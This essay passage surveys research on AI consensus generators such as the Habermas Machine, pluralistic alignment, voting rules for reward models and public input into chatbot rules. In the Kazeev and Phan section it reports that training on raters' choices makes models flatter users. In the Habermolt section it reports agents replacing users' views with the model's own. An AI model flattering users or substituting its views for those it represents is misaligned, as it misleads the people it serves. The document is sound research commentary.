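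Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what sort of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus conflicts with letting people reach their own conclusions by talking to each other.

Getting Habermas wrong would not make the machine less useful. Palomo Hernández's more practical charge is that the process cannot end with the discovery that the parties' positions are irreconcilable. This is partly true. An election among statements always produces a winner, even if everyone dislikes all of them, so users need to look at the endorsement ratings as well as the result. The winning statement can still be that the group is divided, and the settled-disagreement reply relies on this. But the system selects for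 endorsement, so a vague sentence about shared concerns will beat a blunt account of the conflict if people rate it higher.

Sætra objects that people who never meet cannot build trust or learn to respect an opponent. The experiments did not measure how participants' attitudes to each other changed, and Sætra warns that the result may be an "illusion of consensus". In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues concede that trust and empathy are largely absent from this kind of mediation. They also report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. People may also be franker in private mediation, where nobody in the group can judge them.

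Science published the 2024 paper alongside *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a commentary by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik. In a passage Philip Ball quotes in *Can science save democracy*, they argue that preventing democratic erosion requires as much attention to institutions, electoral rules and elites as to the behavior of individuals. Even a good group statement is therefore limited in what it can achieve.

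Endorsement therefore works better as a target for some tasks than for others. A committee that has to sign a joint text needs wording its members can accept, and the experiments show that the machine is good at finding it. But when people are still working out what they think, a system that maximises predicted endorsement could win their endorsement by sparing them the effort of deciding.

### Measuring the discussion instead

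*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial that used AI to prepare people for a discussion, which they then held without it. Michiel Bakker, a joint first author of both consensus papers, co-wrote it. In the trial, 1,173 people in the United States discussed a policy by text chat in 391 groups of three. The topics were public broadcasting funds, work requirements for Medicaid, and police use of live facial recognition.

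Before the chat, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that was instructed to remain neutral. It asked what they knew, what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The main outcome was the score on the Discourse Quality Index, which rates messages on qualities such as how well they justify a position and whether they show respect for counterarguments.

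Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had written alone. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit was mainly in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

Opinions also converged, although nobody asked these groups to endorse anything. During the discussion, the gap between the two most extreme members narrowed by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale in the video groups, 0.45 in the writing groups and 0.56 in the chatbot groups. The reported significance tests compare each figure only with zero, so the chatbot's advantage here is uncertain. The video groups moved closer together just by talking, whereas reading other people's opinions had no such effect in the UK experiments. Being able to answer back may therefore matter, but the two studies measured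 convergence differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

One problem with the index is that the same language model ran the chatbot and assigned the scores, although the researchers checked a sample of 108 messages by hand. Flechtner argues that such indices capture how people talk, not whether they reason together. In Flechtner's experiments, groups of AI agents scored about as well as humans on an automated version of the index, but their gains on the Deliberative Reason Index were only about 30% as large as the humans'.

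Li and colleagues asked participants how well they understood the other side's reasons, which is closer to what Flechtner wants to measure. Before the discussion, chatbot users rated their understanding 0.17 standard deviations higher than people who had written alone. After the discussion, the difference was no longer significant.

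## What later alignment research has taken from the work

Researchers combine AI with social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, in two ways. In what Halpern and colleagues call "social choice for AI", researchers use voting theory to work out how a model should behave when the people it serves disagree. In "AI for social choice", a model helps people make their own collective decisions. Both DeepMind systems are examples of the second. Each writes a text for a particular group, whose members can reject it, and the group's decisions do not change how a chatbot answers anyone else.

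A system that predicts each person's judgment and combines the predictions under an explicit rule could choose a chatbot's answers as well as a group statement, though. Halpern and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for both uses, but the 2024 paper only under AI for social choice. The team had seen the link by February 2023, when Michiel Bakker presented the 2022 work at MIT. The slides by Bakker and colleagues included one on using collective decisions to "align" AI models, which put ChatGPT and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow next to questions such as whether the UK should allow more immigration.

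### Consensus and three kinds of pluralism

Suppose three members of a group of five want to lower the voting age to 16 and two do not. The Habermas Machine would look for a statement that all five could endorse, perhaps that schools should teach more about politics and that any change should start with local elections. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three other ways a system could respond to people who disagree, none of which requires the group to agree on anything.

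An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Such a model would set out the cases for 16 and 18, and perhaps for other options that nobody in this group had raised. The danger is false balance, where a fringe view gets the same space as a well-supported one.

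A steerable model answers faithfully from the perspective the user picks. If a user asked it to answer as the two opponents would, it would argue for keeping the voting age at 18. If the perspective is as broad as a nationality or a religion, the answer may be a stereotype.

A distributional model reproduces the spread of answers in a population. If 60% of people wanted to lower the voting age, the model would say yes about 60% of the time when asked repeatedly. This is useful for simulating a survey, but the model also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

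Sorensen and colleagues suspected that ordinary alignment training makes models worse at matching the spread of answers people give. They tested several models on multiple-choice survey questions before and after this training, and measured the distance between the distributions of the models' answers and people's, where 0 means the two are identical. For US respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. GPT-3 hardly changed on these questions, and its answers on a personality test moved closer to people's. These models are now old, but the pattern is what one would expect if training pushes a 60/40 split towards the majority's answer.

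Elsewhere in the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues use the 2022 system as an example of what they call a jury-pluralistic approach, in which the developer chooses a jury, estimates how each juror would score an answer, and combines the scores with a social welfare function. They reprint the formula from the 2022 paper and suggest varying α, although this made no reliable difference in the 2022 experiments. They also overstate one result, writing that users preferred the consensus statements to any individual human-written one, when participants sometimes preferred a human opinion.

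### Who votes, and on what

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) make a general case for using voting theory in alignment. Every developer who trains on human feedback must decide whose feedback to collect, what to ask for and how to combine it, and many give these choices little thought. Conitzer and colleagues expect that a more principled approach would produce fairer systems that more people accept. They also expect it to help with factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to overlook something important.

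They show how much the choice of rule can matter with an example in which 23 people rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda rule, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Head to head, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is a cycle. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, and elects B, and the Schulze method would also elect B. Ordinary reward-model training on the pooled comparisons, which approximates the Borda rule, would favor C.

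Conitzer and colleagues propose several points at which a developer could apply an explicit rule for combining people's judgments. A jury could rank each set of answers, and the developer could train the reward model on the combined ranking. Or the developer could train a model to predict how people with particular characteristics would rate an answer, then combine its predictions for a representative sample of people.

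The proposal closest to the DeepMind systems skips fine-tuning. For each prompt, a pretrained model writes many answers, simulated evaluators vote on them, and the user receives the winner. Conitzer and colleagues describe this family of methods as similar to the 2022 system. But participants in the DeepMind experiments read the winning statement and could give it a low rating. The simulated evaluators stand in for people who may never see the answer and so can't notice if the model has misjudged them.

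### Representatives, fact-checks and slates

Three later projects, all co-written by Bakker and none by Sheahan, extend the DeepMind work directly. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2023), Jarrett and colleagues ask whether an AI agent could take a person's place in a consensus procedure. According to the summary in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the outcome it would have reached with that person present, and fine-tuned language models can come close to this. The standard is easy to meet when the outcome is not in doubt. If four members of a group of five already agree, almost any representative of the fifth will leave the result unchanged, including one that gets the fifth person's view wrong.

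*Supernotes*, by De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), applies the idea to Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, and most posts with proposed notes never have one displayed. The researchers had a language model combine the proposed notes into many candidates. A second model, trained on past ratings, then picked the candidate most likely to win support from people who usually disagree. In a test on 100 posts, participants preferred the result to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. The method has the same structure as the 2022 system, but the notes make factual claims that readers can check.

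Habermolt, a platform built by Low and colleagues, goes furthest. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them, stores what it learns, and then joins online deliberations by itself. There it submits an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements and can write new ones. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winner. When someone adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider their rankings, so there is always a current result. By May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

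Low and colleagues report several problems with their agents. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic (average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical), though the comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same few words about technical safety governance. Agents with more information about their users did not write more distinctive opinions, which suggests that the language model's own views were replacing some of the users' views.

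Users can correct anything their agent has written, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted opinions through a platform-hosted agent had ever revised one. In the Habermas Machine, people's own critiques improved the statements. Delegating to an agent saves people that effort but also removes most of the human checking.

The researchers also compared ten ways of producing the final statement. Without asking the users, two AI judges assessed whether each agent's user would prefer the statement to a simple summary, and rated how easily a policymaker could act on it. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly actionable. They report that the deployed method was the most representative, while a summariser told to be specific was the most actionable but did not represent the agents. But the judges disagreed about how well the specific statement represented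 the agents. It beat the simple summary in only 26% of one judge's clear verdicts but in 87% of the other's, close to the deployed method's 93%. The trade-off therefore depends heavily on which judge is right.

Generative social choice, a parallel line of research, replaces the single consensus statement with several. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (including David Parkes, a co-author of the 2024 DeepMind paper) select a slate of statements that represents a population proportionally. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The method guarantees that no 20 people could all rate a statement left off the slate at, say, 6 or higher while all rating their assigned statements below 6. If 60 of the 100 wanted to lower the voting age and 40 did not, the 40 opponents would be enough to claim two of the five statements. In a survey about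 personalised chatbots, 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the slate. A slate is more informative than a consensus statement when a group wants to know where it stands, but a committee cannot sign five statements that contradict each other.

### Making the voting rule replaceable

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites the 2022 paper only as an example of AI that supports consensus-building, but arrives at a similar design for choosing an assistant's answers. Each member of a jury has a personalised reward model, a weighted sum of a few components that all jurors share. The jurors' models rank the candidate answers, and a voting rule picks one. The rule is separate from the reward models, so a developer can replace it without retraining anything. Freedman's default is instant runoff, which has the same protection against clones as the Schulze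 method.

A developer can keep a system current as values change by regularly recruiting new jurors and retiring old ones, since adding a juror only requires estimating a handful of weights from a few comparisons. Suppose the population's values move by at most δ between recruitment rounds. Jurors recruited j rounds ago then come from a population whose values were at most jδ away from today's. A jury drawn equally from the last ω rounds is on average out of date by at most (ω − 1)δ/2, or 2δ for five rounds. Drawing from more rounds makes the jury larger but more out of date.

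Freedman tested the voting step on simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with values set by hand along six moral dimensions such as care, authority and purity. Juries of 30 used four voting rules to choose between answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The four rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury mixed centuries. On marriage, for example, instant runoff favored one answer and Borda another.

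This may help explain why changing the welfare function had so little effect in 2022. People recruited from one country at one time may not differ enough for the choice of function to matter, whereas an assistant with users worldwide would face wider disagreement. But a test with three questions and invented jurors can only show that the choice sometimes matters, not how often it would in practice.

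### Public input on an assistant's rules

The projects most closely tied to the values of actual chatbots take a different approach, called collective alignment, in which researchers ask members of the public how a model should behave and use the answers to write or revise its rules. Anthropic had already developed constitutional AI, in which a model judges and revises answers according to a written list of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) let about 1,000 US adults propose principles and vote on each other's proposals through Polis, an online platform that groups participants by how they vote.

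The researchers multiplied the groups' agreement rates to find principles with support across the groups. A principle with 90% support in one group and 40% in another scores 0.36, while one with 65% in both scores about 0.42. This is the product rule from the 2022 paper's family of welfare functions, applied to groups instead of individuals. The researchers turned the successful proposals into a constitution and trained a model on it. This model showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and it did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

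In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI similarly asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the intended behavior. People mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not.

These projects resemble the DeepMind work more in aim than in method. In both projects, people judged principles or answers themselves, while the DeepMind systems write a compromise and predict who will accept it. Tessler and colleagues cite *Collective Constitutional AI* as one of several parallel efforts to use language models in democratic processes.

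Voting on principles also doesn't settle what to do when two popular principles conflict in a particular conversation. As Halpern and colleagues observe, someone or something then has to exercise discretion. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters that each rank the possible answers. That would make the discretion visible, since the developer would have to state how much weight each principle gets.

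### From five people to a thousand

Public input on an assistant's rules needs far more people than the Habermas Machine's groups of about five. Language models can now read thousands of opinions at once, but Tessler and colleagues doubt that enlarging the group would be enough. A system rewarded for endorsement by 1,000 people might produce something short and bland, because somebody would object to every specific claim.

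It would also be hard to tell whether the statement was accurate. Participants' opinions in the 2024 experiments averaged 65 words, so 1,000 opinions would come to 65,000 words. Few people would read all that to check whether the machine had invented an opinion or ignored one. Tessler and colleagues treat this as a case of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks too large or difficult for people to check directly. One remedy is to have another model criticise the statement. They cite evidence that such critiques help people find more flaws, although the reader then has to judge the critiques as well.

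They think the most promising remedy is to work in stages. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine writes a statement for each table, then looks for agreement among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. This produces 111 statements, and checking any one of them means reading only ten shorter texts. In slides from 2023, Bakker had already pointed to earlier research that used the same technique, in which a model summarised whole books by summarising sections and then summarising the summaries.

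Nobody has yet shown that the staged version works for deliberation. As with electoral districts, a view can have a majority at every stage without majority support overall. For example, a view held by six people at each of six tables, in each of six clusters, could prevail with only 216 supporters out of 1,000. Random seating makes this unlikely, but it could weaken minorities. A minority of 20% spread evenly across the room would have two members at every table and could lose a little of its position at each stage. The Habermas Machine gave minorities at least proportional influence in groups of five, but the later stages would work from the tables' statements, so anything those statements omit would be lost.

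### Norms that a vote should not settle

In *Position*, a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object to aligning AI with aggregated preferences, however fairly a system combines them. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but as raters they tend to reward answers that agree with them, so training on their choices produces flattery. Some widely held values are also harmful. Kazeev and Phan cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon called taking a bribe "never justifiable".

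Kazeev and Phan propose minimum standards that no vote can lower. An assistant should try to solve the user's problem competently, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. These limits hold even when breaking them would help, so an assistant may not exaggerate a treatment's benefits to persuade a patient to keep taking it. Where these standards are met, Kazeev and Phan welcome pluralism. They recommend the Overton approach for questions where reasonable people weigh values differently, which would seem to include the voting age.

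The pluralists already accept some limits, as Kazeev and Phan acknowledge. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to exclude unsafe answers from the Overton window and to refuse to steer a model towards hate speech. They also suggest that a similar limit could keep a distributional model from repeating harmful opinions. Kazeev and Phan want developers to state such limits openly and put them first. They think the limits should rest on external standards, such as whether a claim is true, because otherwise the limits become one more preference to aggregate.

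Their own examples put that last step in doubt. By their count, hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring advice to be lawful would not rule out recommending it there. Accuracy requires an assistant to report the evidence of harm, but not to conclude that the practice is wrong. Ruling it out takes a moral judgment about what children are owed, and people disagree about that. Somebody still has to decide what goes into the floor, and therefore whose values count.

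The accuracy requirement is easier to defend, and it exposes a gap in the DeepMind systems, because five people who share a false belief can all endorse a statement that repeats it. Tessler and colleagues say that the Habermas Machine's designers deliberately set aside the quality of information to concentrate on combining opinions fairly. They suggest giving participants an AI assistant with vetted sources before they write their opinions. A developer could also remove false statements before the simulated election, so that the group decides only questions of value. Tessler and colleagues warn that efforts to improve a debate in this way can turn into "cooking the books" if they silence minority views.
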